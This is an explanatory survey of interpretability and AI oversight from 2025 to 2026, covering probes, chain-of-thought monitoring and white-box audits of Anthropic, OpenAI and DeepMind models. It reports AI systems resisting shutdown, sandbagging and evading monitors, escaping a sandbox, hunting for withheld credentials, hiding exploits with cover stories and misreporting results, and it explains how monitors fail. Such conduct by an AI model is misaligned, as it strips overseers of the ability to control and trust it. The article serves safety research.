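Accounts of the target also differ on what does the detecting. Amodei wrote that interpretability would detect most model problems, but Gülen (2025), in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, reported that Anthropic would detect them. The company could meet that second goal entirely with behavioural tests. To show that interpretability had met Amodei's goal, researchers would have to run the same audits with and without the white-box tools. Neel Nanda disputed within weeks that interpretability could be relied on in this way.

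### What he asked of governments

Amodei favored requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from one another, and the public could see which were behaving more responsibly. Anthropic had already suggested similar disclosure rules for California. Amodei did not want governments to require scans yet, because it was unclear what a law should require companies to do.

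He also asked for export controls on advanced chips to China. He argued that if democracies had a lead of a year or two, they could use part of it to make interpretability more dependable before building the most powerful systems. A two-year lead would cover most, but not all, of the gap between the dates in his example above.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for investment in interpretability. In the essay, Amodei had asked governments for disclosure and export controls, not investment. California acted on disclosure that September by passing a transparency law, SB 53.

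By late 2026, Amodei was asking for much more than light-touch rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators embedded in companies, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and control over the pace of development. The principles don't mention interpretability, although auditors and embedded evaluators could use it. He was still urging the United States to maintain its export controls.

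### Where the goal stands in December 2026

In the 2025 essay, Amodei doubted that companies would slow down for safety, even within democratic countries, without truly compelling evidence of danger. He thought interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence.

Amodei (2026) did call for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, but for other reasons. He pointed to AI's growing role in building its own successors and to the alarming behavior of a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for on targets including the AI company Hugging Face.

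According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, the September essay lists interpretability among the kinds of work that would benefit from more time. In the November sequel, Amodei writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it. He therefore still considers interpretability important, but now wants to slow AI development as well as speed up interpretability.

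Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals, does not mention the 2027 target. In an update of 19 October 2026, Anthropic reported that interpretability had become an important part of how it assesses its models' alignment, and retired the roadmap's alignment goal in its current form. Using interpretability regularly is progress towards the target, but it doesn't show what share of problems interpretability finds.

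The target is therefore still open. If "by 2027" means before the year begins, Anthropic has until the end of this month; otherwise it has another year. Published tests do not show that interpretability has reached the target. White-box tools gave a clear average gain only on AuditBench's easiest models, and they did not help with the naturally occurring oddities that Karvonen and colleagues collected. In Anthropic's audit, the auditors caught all three planted saboteurs, but that result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and they did not rely on interpretability alone.

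## 2025 to 2026: from proof of alignment to one signal among several

Shortly before Amodei published his essay on the urgency of interpretability, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind cut back its research on sparse autoencoders. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from that team reported that the autoencoders had performed worse than ordinary probes on a task where the researchers had expected them to do better. In May, Nanda argued that interpretability was unlikely ever to make anyone highly confident that a very advanced AI system was safe. He thought developers should use it anyway, as one imperfect check among several.

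### Harmful requests in disguise

The DeepMind task was to detect harmful requests from users. A request still counted as harmful if a jailbreak got the model to comply, so a detector had to identify what the user wanted rather than whether the model refused.

The researchers reasoned that if autoencoders were ever going to help with goals such as finding deception, they should already do something that simpler tools couldn't. They expected probes built on autoencoder features to do better on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary probe can use every number in the activations, so it may learn accidental differences between its two sets of examples. A probe limited to a few autoencoder features should have to rely on relevant concepts, such as danger or violence, which should still apply when the wording changes.

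The probes' training set contained 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from one public collection and ordinary instructions from another. Some of the harmful requests had jailbreaks attached. Some harmful-looking prompts were innocuous, for instance because they asked only how many words the text contained. The 3,850 prompts in the final test came from other collections and included two jailbreaks and two ways of making harmful-looking prompts innocuous that were not in the training set.

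On activations from one layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the ordinary probe had an AUROC of 100% on familiar kinds of prompt and 99.9% on new ones. The best single autoencoder feature could not separate the training examples. A probe with about 20 features handled familiar prompts almost perfectly but did clearly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

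Part of the problem was that the autoencoder discarded information. When the researchers trained an ordinary probe on the rebuilt activations $\hat{h}$ instead of the originals $h$, its score hardly changed on familiar prompts but fell by four to five percentage points on new ones.

The autoencoders did help with the data. One of the features that best separated the two sets responded to question marks, which showed that only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this and similar differences before the final comparison. That probably helped the ordinary probe, which would otherwise have learned them too, so the result somewhat understates what the autoencoders contributed.

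Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions on a wide range of datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Autoencoder probes performed best on a few datasets but not consistently, and simpler methods could find the same kinds of flaw in the data. However, Anthropic researchers had found that autoencoders were slightly better at detecting misuse of biology.

Smith and colleagues said the probing result alone would not have changed their plans. They were no longer sure that even a perfect autoencoder should win at probing, since "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. But other groups had found autoencoders disappointing for steering models and for removing knowledge from them, and most of the successes seemed contrived. The team thought that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find a use where they beat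 the alternatives. The team kept autoencoders as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour and moved most of its effort elsewhere.

The team had not expected probes to work so well with so little compute, and suggested that developers could already use them to monitor their most advanced models. Nanda later told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called a boring technique that works.

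### Why Nanda gave up on proof

Nanda's argument in May was partly a response to Amodei. Even if a deceptive model's internals are harder to fake than its answers, Nanda argued, it does not follow that interpretability is a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, let alone the only one. He had previously believed both claims himself. He first framed his post as a reply to the claim that interpretability is the only route, but after rereading Amodei's essay he added a correction saying that it did not explicitly go that far.

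He suggested that "highly reliable" might mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, but his argument does not depend on the exact figure.

Nanda's main difficulty was proving a negative, since an investigator who finds no deceptive circuit may have missed it. He asked whether the investigator would need to understand 90% of the model, or 99%, or 99.99%. She also has no answer key to check her understanding against. Models seem to combine some clean mechanisms with a long tail of special cases and half-learned habits. Nanda guessed that deception would be among the clean mechanisms, but he wasn't sure. Like Hubinger, he thought that a clever enough model might learn to mislead the tools.

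A commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could get around this by running only that part and leaving out the rest, including any deception in it. One reply was that existing explanations cover perhaps 20 to 50% of the small pieces of a model they address. Another was that the exact strengths of an autoencoder's features may carry extra information, so the part researchers believe they understand could still contain something they don't.

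Nanda's other complaint was that people held behavioural testing to a standard they did not apply to interpretability. A model may recognise a test and behave well for that reason, which is a serious flaw. He did not think it was clearly worse than the flaws of white-box methods, and he thought testers had plenty of black-box ideas left to try. They could:

- have another model read the reasoning that a model writes down and look for bad intent
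- edit that reasoning so that the model believes it has already concluded that nobody is testing it
- question many copies separately and look for inconsistent stories
- train the model to be more forthcoming, or give it false beliefs that might trick it into revealing itself

One objection was that these methods look powerful because researchers test them on models that haven't been trained very hard to seem friendly. Companies put far more work into how a commercial chatbot comes across, so its internals may be more reliable evidence than what it says. Nanda agreed in principle, but said he had picked ideas that he thought could still work on models trained this way. Another commenter pointed out that AI control research usually assumes such methods will fail, and relies mostly on showing that a model cannot do certain things.

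Nanda presented his pessimism about reliable interpretability as a forecast about future research, which is always uncertain, and not as proof that it was impossible. He said he couldn't predict what thousands of AI researchers might discover. He was also pessimistic about every other safeguard against superintelligence. He was more hopeful about the systems that come before it, which could be dangerous but should be much easier to check.

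### What a second signal is worth

Nanda argued that interpretability can help with those earlier systems even if it is less accurate than behavioural testing, as long as it makes different mistakes.

Suppose 10% of a developer's models are misaligned. A behavioural test misses 20% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. A white-box test is much weaker at finding misaligned models, missing half of them, and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, the numbers left after each stage would be:

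| Stage | Misaligned | Sound | Share misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Passed the behavioural test | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |
| Passed both, if their errors are independent | 10 | about 770 | 1.3% |
| Passed both, if the white-box test catches nothing new | 20 | about 770 | 2.5% |

When the errors are independent, adding the weak test nearly halves the remaining risk. In the last row, adding it makes a clean record slightly weaker evidence of alignment, because it removes 40 sound models and no misaligned ones.

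If $q$ is the chance that the white-box test also misses a model that the behavioural test has missed, the share of misaligned models among those that pass both is

$$\frac{20q}{20q + 769.5}$$

This is below the original 2.4% whenever $q$ is below 0.95, so the white-box test helps as long as it flags the missed models more often than it flags sound ones. Proof is much harder to achieve than this. To bring the share down to 0.1%, the test would have to catch about 96% of the models that behavioural testing missed. Five weak, independent tests would also bring it down to 0.1%, but together with the behavioural test they would wrongly flag about 30% of the sound models.

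A developer needs to know how often a new tool catches what the existing ones miss, which the tool's overall accuracy doesn't measure. The evidence for autoencoders is discouraging. When Kantamneni and colleagues combined several kinds of probe, they found no way of adding autoencoders that consistently beat combinations of ordinary probes. But these were all white-box methods reading the same activations, so the result is weak evidence about whether a probe would catch problems missed in conversation with the model.

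Nanda had more specific uses in mind than a single combined verdict. A probe takes so little compute that a developer could run it on every answer and call in a more resource-intensive check whenever it fires. Steering might make behavioural tests more informative by changing a model's internal representation of whether it is being tested. And if a model did something alarming, such as putting a security hole in important code, investigators could use interpretability to find possible explanations that nobody had thought of. They wouldn't need to trust the tool, because they could check those explanations by other means.

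### The pragmatic programme

In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team turned this outlook into general advice in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It recommends that researchers choose a problem whose solution would help advanced AI go well, then find a *proxy task*, a measurable version of the problem that they can study in today's models. It also advises trying the simplest methods first and building new ones only when those fail.

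In one of the team's own investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems at a computer terminal, where it had to run a command to get each new problem. A message warned that requesting the next problem would shut the machine down before the model had finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation.

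The researchers read the model's written reasoning, in which it seemed confused. It could not both finish the problems and permit the shutdown, and it sometimes put the problems first. When the researchers rewrote the prompt to say that the shutdown took absolute priority, the model complied every time. They ended the investigation there, without using any white-box method.

The team bluntly criticised its earlier work. It had spent much of 2024 making autoencoders rebuild activations more accurately with fewer active features, but it could not say what a given improvement allowed anyone to do. It learned much more from trying to use the autoencoders. Its favourite example of a simple method working well came from Anthropic, whose researchers wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from behaving differently when it recognised a test. Autoencoders did no better at this than a steering direction made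 from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

Proxy tasks can mislead too. Google DeepMind gives the hypothetical example of a lie detector that catches only models that write something like "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a benchmark of such cases but fail to catch a model that was deceiving people strategically.

Jack Lindsey, who leads the Anthropic team behind the Sonnet work, uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. He is wary of focusing on them earlier because his team has often found something interesting only after weeks of following its curiosity. DeepMind accepted that this worked for him, but noted that his team examines new models before almost anyone else, so it has a good chance of finding something interesting by chance. DeepMind advises most researchers to set a deadline for open-ended exploration.

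The critic who calls the pragmatic approach a trap goes further than Lindsey and fears that only the metric will end up mattering. The critic's example is a tool that uses one language model to describe another's activations in plain words. Its developers acknowledge that they can't tell which part of an activation led to a description, and that the tool may describe reasoning that isn't there. It could therefore score well on a metric without explaining anything, and might also give false reassurance.

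DeepMind's partial answer is that a proxy task can itself test understanding. If a researcher claims that a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses requests, she can predict that removing it will make the model comply, and then see whether it does. This helps justify research that yields predictions within a year or two, but does little for work whose predictions might be a decade away. The team says it is sceptical of long-term bets without milestones.

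### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended such a bet in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which he described as his personal opinion. He compared pragmatic methods to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each message gives the programmer a little information, and she can easily misunderstand what the program is doing. A proper debugger lets her see what it is doing, and she often finds that several of her assumptions were false.

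Gao also argued that if nobody knows why a safety method works, nobody can predict when it will stop working. Advanced AI will probably look quite different from current models, so he wanted knowledge that would still apply to it. He disputed the claim that ambitious work lacks feedback, since researchers can replace a model's activations with ones predicted from their explanation and see how much worse it performs, or apply causal scrubbing. By his account, every existing technique scored zero on the strictest measures anyone had devised, which left plenty of room to measure progress.

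The best evidence for his side is Gao, Rajaram and colleagues' *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, leaving as few as about one in a thousand non-zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons. For 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform each one. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

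One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The model still did the task when the researchers held everything outside the circuit at its average value, but it did badly when they removed only the circuit.

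Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the preceding tokens. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.25 among 8 tokens but only 0.05 among 40, so the researchers predicted that the model would fail to notice the nesting in a long enough list. The complete model did fail on long lists. The researchers had used a mechanism to find an error they would otherwise have had no particular reason to test for, which is what auditors want interpretability to do.

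The tasks were tiny, however, and the researchers took about a day to interpret each circuit by hand. They say that such models are very inefficient to train, are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones, and are still hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They have early results from linking a sparse model to an ordinary one to help explain the ordinary model. OpenAI called the project "a very ambitious bet". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, responded to Gao's 2025 announcement of the paper by asking how the method would scale to the circuits behind a model's goals and principles, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons.

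A commenter on Gao's essay questioned whether full understanding is a coherent goal, since no person could hold all of a large model's detail in mind. Even a researcher who answered one question at a time, looking up whatever was relevant, would need to know the whole model to be certain of her answer, because she would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere that would overturn it. If she settled for a well-supported answer without certainty, the commenter saw little to distinguish her from a pragmatist.

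Another commenter thought the approaches differed in how far they could go. Once developers act on a warning signal, they put pressure on models to avoid setting it off, and a signal that nobody understands may fail without anyone noticing. Researchers who understood the mechanism could find out what had gone wrong and fix the cause. This is the best reason to keep funding ambitious work alongside probes, but it depends on that work succeeding in time, and nobody has shown that it will.

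### Hendrycks against the mechanistic approach

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) had already argued for giving up most of this research in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, sees a neural network as a complex system like the weather. He doubts that anyone can explain a model by following its neurons, just as meteorologists don't forecast rain by following molecules.

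The essay also argues that a leading model is too large for a short summary to capture fully. The model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers would hardly have needed such a large model. A summary can describe the main patterns, but it has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

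This is a strong objection to enumerative safety but a weaker one to other uses of interpretability, because an investigator who suspects one particular flaw doesn't need a summary of the entire model. The essay's historical evidence is also uneven. It concludes that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent", but its examples include methods for highlighting parts of a picture, which never traced circuits. Its best example is a DeepMind study of a 70-billion-parameter model. After months of work, the researchers had found components that seemed to perform one task, but these did worse when the format of the questions changed slightly.

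Hendrycks still wants people to look inside models. He favours *representation engineering*, which identifies patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a concept such as honesty, and then strengthens or weakens them. He helped develop this approach, so he is not a neutral judge of it. In practice it resembles the probes and steering directions that DeepMind now recommends. Hendrycks and Hiscott therefore disagree with the DeepMind team more about whether circuits deserve further investment than about which tools to use. DeepMind still wants some researchers to pursue reverse engineering, while Hendrycks would plan on the assumption that it will fail.

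### The decline in readable reasoning

Among imperfect safeguards, Nanda thought *chain-of-thought monitoring* was an easier gain than interpretability. This means reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent, and Segerie had also favoured it. Models don't always write down their real reasons, but Nanda argued that a model working at the limit of its ability probably has to write out intermediate steps, so the text should contain important information.

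He knew this might not last, and in an interview with Robert Wiblin he called the arrangement convenient but "very fragile". A commenter on his May post who worked on AI control expected that the models most in need of control might reason in a form nobody could read. The commenter said that control research had basically assumed this from the start. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues co-wrote a paper in mid-2025 that also described monitoring a model's reasoning as fragile.

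On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reported that the system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

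The evidence comes mostly from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to hide, so it shows Astra's ability to hide rather than its tendency to do so. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI considers Astra better aligned overall, but some of the evidence for this may depend on the same monitoring, and a model that reveals less could draw fewer flags without behaving any better. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was concealing messages in ordinary-looking text. It also suggested that evasion might be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits Nanda's point about difficult tasks.

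Astra's design worried some safety researchers for another reason. It reportedly uses a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers several times and so can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), these researchers feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all, though they did not necessarily think the loops had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

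Chain-of-thought monitoring may still be the easier gain. OpenAI continues to rely on it, and has extended its monitoring for misalignment to all outside use of Astra that involves tools. But Nanda's ranking looks less secure than it did in May 2025, and other parts of the pragmatic programme also depend on readable reasoning. For example, the DeepMind researchers explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown by reading what it had written. Nanda's layered monitor has a similar weakness, since a probe might correctly flag an answer, but the model that then reads the reasoning might find nothing wrong and dismiss the alarm.

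OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit a model's alignment that don't rely on its chain of thought. White-box tools are an obvious candidate, though Astra's results don't make them more accurate. In the example with 1,000 models, suppose the first test is reading the chain of thought, and its miss rate rises from 20% to 40%. The share of misaligned models among those that pass then rises from 2.4% to 4.7%. Adding the weak white-box test, with independent errors, lowers this share to 2.5%. That reduction is about twice as large as before, but the developer now needs both tests to get roughly the same result as the first test used to give alone.

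## 2025 to 2026: interpretability evidence in release decisions

In September 2025, Anthropic used white-box tools as a second check on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report released with the model, describes this as, to the company's knowledge, the first such audit of a leading model.

The researchers were mainly interested in *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that a situation looked like a test, and models that write this seldom go on to do anything harmful. Even if Anthropic had discarded those transcripts and scored only the rest, the model might have recognised some of the remaining tests without saying so, in which case its good behaviour might not carry over to real use.

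### Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The researchers first compared the final model with a version from earlier in the last phase of its training. They ran one sparse autoencoder on both and looked for features that had become more active on Anthropic's tests of misbehaviour. The ten features that increased most included several for fakery, such as one for suspicious content and one for machine-generated text. One set of tests used *honeypots*, invented situations that give the model a chance to do something wrong. For this set, the researchers measured feature activity only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about tests could not explain the increase.

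They also exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor, Sonnet 4. A language model gives each possible next token a score $s$, and the researchers computed new scores from the two models:

$$s_{\text{amplified}} = s_{4.5} + \alpha\,(s_{4.5} - s_{4})$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a token that scores 2 in Sonnet 4 and 3 in Sonnet 4.5 scores 4 in the amplified version. The amplified version described a honeypot as a test even where Sonnet 4.5 had not. Anthropic took this as a hint that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it.

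To test whether this recognition affected behaviour, the researchers steered against it using 14 directions. Ten were autoencoder features for concepts such as fakery, fiction and living in a simulation. The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one that calls the scenario fictional and one that calls it real. The researchers suppressed each direction in turn, at every token, and gave the model the tests again.

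| Test | Model mentioned a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | At most a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In one honeypot, Sonnet 4.5 played a company's assistant that had been sharing the firm's techniques with students. An inspection was coming, and a maintenance period would let the assistant delete the evidence without leaving a record. The model normally refused. With one of the directions suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Its original refusal had not mentioned a test, so an auditor who only searched for mentions of testing would have counted the refusal as ordinary good behaviour.

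### How much of the good behaviour was genuine

Steering might cause misbehaviour by damaging the model. As a control, the researchers steered with ten randomly chosen autoencoder features at the same strength, and saw no misaligned actions on the honeypots. This control is a better comparison for the autoencoder features than for the directions from prompt pairs, because Anthropic had not standardised the strengths of those directions. The file deletion came from steering with a prompt-pair direction. The model deleted the files without writing any reasoning about it, which is unusual for misbehaviour on these tests, and Anthropic acknowledged that the steering might have impaired the model's thinking.

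The 9% figure is the highest result among 14 directions, at steering strengths the researchers had adjusted to get a large effect, in situations designed as temptations. It may therefore be higher than the rate at which Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in practice. It could also be too low if the steering left some of the awareness in place.

Without steering, the older model, Sonnet 4, misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypots, which is too close to 9% to tell apart with only 100 prompts. On the sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved over 40% of the time, while Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved only a few percent of the time even when steered. Test awareness therefore seems to explain some of the improvement between the two models but leave much of it unexplained. The researchers also checked 1,000 unsteered runs of the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5. In runs where the model did not mention a test, the four features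 from the first comparison predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance.

Anthropic found no sign that Sonnet 4.5 was trying to fool its testers, though it called the experiments "far from airtight". It suspected instead that recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. Anthropic released the model and judged it very likely one of the most trustworthy systems yet released. The audit had made some behavioural scores less convincing but did not change the decision.

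Anthropic discounted a set of tests of its next small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, that involved blackmail, attempted murder and financial crimes. It declined to publish full results for these scenarios, according to a passage of the model's card quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Haiku had often written that the scenarios were tests, and Anthropic expected that it had recognised them in the other transcripts too. The model's written remarks were enough for Anthropic to make this decision without steering.

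### Descriptions of activations in words

Anthropic repeated the exercise on later models. For Claude Opus 4.5, it again steered against test awareness and also monitored features in cases where the model had deceived people by omission. By February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) published the card for Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers also had a tool that describes activations in ordinary language.

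Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, relies heavily on this tool, which the company calls an activation verbalizer. The researchers made it by training an earlier version of Mythos Preview to write a summary of the activations from a single token. Because the summaries can contain invented details, Anthropic gives weight to a concept mainly when it appears in them consistently, especially across several tokens.

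The researchers applied the verbalizer to their automated audits, in which another model invents situations and talks to Mythos Preview. They first removed the conversations that openly mentioned testing, then read the activations at the start of the model's turn. In 7.6% of turns they found signs that the model recognised a test, and in most of these the model wrote nothing about being tested. A further 9.4% of turns were unclear.

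The card's summary gives a figure of about 29%, which matches the share of conversations with at least one turn of unspoken test awareness. More than half of investigations, which can contain several conversations, had such a turn, though some end with a debriefing that discusses testing. The researchers also examined 465 transcripts of coding work inside Anthropic, and only seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) showed signs of test awareness. The difference is large, but ordinary coding is also much less dramatic than an audit about shutdown or nuclear smuggling. Anthropic acknowledged that a real high-stakes situation might also look like a test to the model.

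There are no known correct answers to check these readings against. A simple probe for test awareness agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, and the card's examples come from transcripts that both tools flagged. In one of them, a customer of an invented credit union asks to add a beneficiary, and the details suggest that he may be suicidal. The model gently offers a crisis line. In its written reasoning, the model treats him as a real person in distress, but the verbalizer's output describes an assistant "being systematically evaluated against a rubric".

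Steering against test awareness made an early version of Mythos Preview moderately more willing to help with misuse, but had limited effect on deception and power-seeking. The controls were directions from neutral pairs of sentences, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. Even when steered, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without steering. Anthropic concluded from the 29% figure and its other evidence that it understood the model's behaviour in unusual cases reasonably well, and the white-box results made it more confident in its behavioural tests.

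### Unauthorised actions by Anthropic's agents

Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review, the first it had held for any model, before letting staff use Mythos Preview widely. Researchers from its alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen checks. One repeated the behavioural audit while suppressing the model's awareness that it was being tested. The researchers found no coherent misaligned goals, and staff got access on 24 February.

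Early versions of the model then caused a few dozen significant incidents. A researcher asked one version to end a particular evaluation job, and it also ended everyone else's similar jobs. Other versions searched the memory of running programs for credentials that staff had chosen not to provide. In a behavioural test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher. The model did both, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked.

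Anthropic acknowledges that the review missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only when staff used the model under monitoring. The review had included too few long sessions of autonomous work, where such behaviour tends to occur. The behaviour was also rare. Anthropic's monitoring system found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts, so a review of 10,000 typical sessions would have had at most a 1% chance of containing one. Reading the model's activations in those sessions wouldn't have helped much, because the relevant features might not have been active in any of them. Hubinger had described a version of this problem in 2022.

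The tools were more useful for examining behavior after it occurred. In one coding session, the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, and designed the exploit to delete itself after running. It wrote a comment giving a plausible reason for the deletion, that it would keep later file comparisons clean. But features for strategic manipulation were active while the model ran the commands, and the verbalizer's output described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

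In another session, the model was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests an accident, but features for cheating became active once it saw the answer. The model submitted the leaked number and widened its margin of error to avoid suspicion. It wrote that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so anyone reading its reasoning could have caught the cover-up. The white-box evidence mainly helped judge whether the broad search was deliberate, and it was inconclusive because the autoencoder may have lacked the relevant feature.

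Two cases from training come closer to showing something the text left out. In one, the model had to complete a task without macros, used them anyway, and set an unused variable, No_macro_used, to true. The verbalizer described this as a signal to potential checkers, although the model had written nothing about a grader. In the other, the model deleted a test file and did not report it. The verbalizer described thoughts about a grader on about 10% of the tokens, but the autoencoder showed no feature for this, perhaps because the autoencoder was too small. The researchers didn't test whether these thoughts influenced what the model did. In both cases the misbehaviour was visible in the transcript, and the verbalizer added only a possible motive.

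### Features that warn and features that cause

A feature with an alarming label may be active during an action without causing it. When Mythos Preview hunted for credentials, a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. Researchers steered this feature to learn its role and found that both weakening and strengthening it made the hunting rarer. When they weakened it, the model tried ordinary methods and didn't consider searching the computer's memory. When they strengthened it, the model more often recognised the task as unsafe and refused. Removing every feature with an alarming label might therefore remove some of what leads the model to refuse unsafe tasks.

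Steering the model with directions for emotions also had a surprising effect on destructive actions. Steering towards calm made them more likely, and steering towards frustration or paranoia made them less likely. Anthropic's explanation is that the model steered towards calm acted at once, while the model steered towards frustration or paranoia spent longer reasoning and identified the risks.

The researchers had less success working out how training had produced the behaviour. They could not tie the changes to particular features, whose effects often shifted during training. Sometimes they did better by searching the training data for key phrases, which turned up examples in which very similar actions were rewarded.

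White-box monitoring did change how Anthropic trained the model. The researchers periodically sampled transcripts from training and flagged any in which a chosen feature, such as one for deception, was more active than in 99% of a reference set. Among 100,000 transcripts like those in the reference set, this rule would flag about 1,000 for each feature, so Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and people read only the most worrying groups.

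In one flagged transcript, the model had to delete some files, but a bug in the exercise left it without the tool for deleting them, so the model emptied them instead. A feature for guilt was active while it considered emptying them. Rewarding the model for a solution that it represented as wrong might have taught it to ignore restrictions elsewhere. Anthropic says it sometimes corrected problems it found this way, but never trained the model directly on feature activations. That fits Amodei's view that developers should keep interpretability mostly separate from training, so that it can serve as a hidden test.

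### Risk ratings and releases

Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment in Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for its earlier models. It attributed the increase to the model's abilities, because a more skilled model can do more damage when something goes wrong, and people give it more freedom and watch it less closely. Anthropic also withheld the model from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Neither decision depended on what the researchers had found in the model's activations, although they believed the model often internally represented its actions as transgressions while committing them.

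Nine days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 after monitoring its internals with the same methods. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested made it behave more deceptively. Anthropic reportedly considered this moderately concerning but still released the model.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its interpretability analyses again indicated that Claude Mythos 5 was aware its occasional reckless actions were transgressive. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of alignment risk in the model's system card from "low" to "very low", to match the card's detailed assessment. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use. This had so far made only a modest difference to the model's behaviour, but the company considered the trend worth watching closely.

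Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, places its white-box analyses in a section on the reliability of the assessment. This fits how Anthropic has used such analyses since Sonnet 4.5, which is mostly to judge how far to trust its behavioural tests. The card again rates alignment risk as very low, mainly because Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which shares its underlying network with Mythos 5, and because Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties.

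*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside review of another 2026 card, questions how independent these checks are. It argues that Anthropic underestimated test awareness and relied on evaluators from largely the same family of models, whose agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It concludes only that some verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods justify, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. The objection also applies to some white-box methods. Anthropic made the Mythos Preview verbalizer from an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and used Claude to sort the transcripts its features had flagged. If the models share a blind spot, the white-box check may repeat the mistake it is meant to catch.

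### Probes in Gemini and the problem of agents

Google DeepMind has applied interpretability to a narrower problem, detecting users who want help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes research that informed the probes now running in public versions of Gemini. Neel Nanda and Rohin Shah were among the researchers, and the design resembles the layered monitor that Nanda had recommended.

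Kramár and colleagues put the cost of running the probe at less than one ten-thousandth of that of asking a language model to judge the prompt. Their main difficulty was long prompts. A simple probe gives each token a score $s_j$ and averages the scores over all $n$ tokens:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j$$

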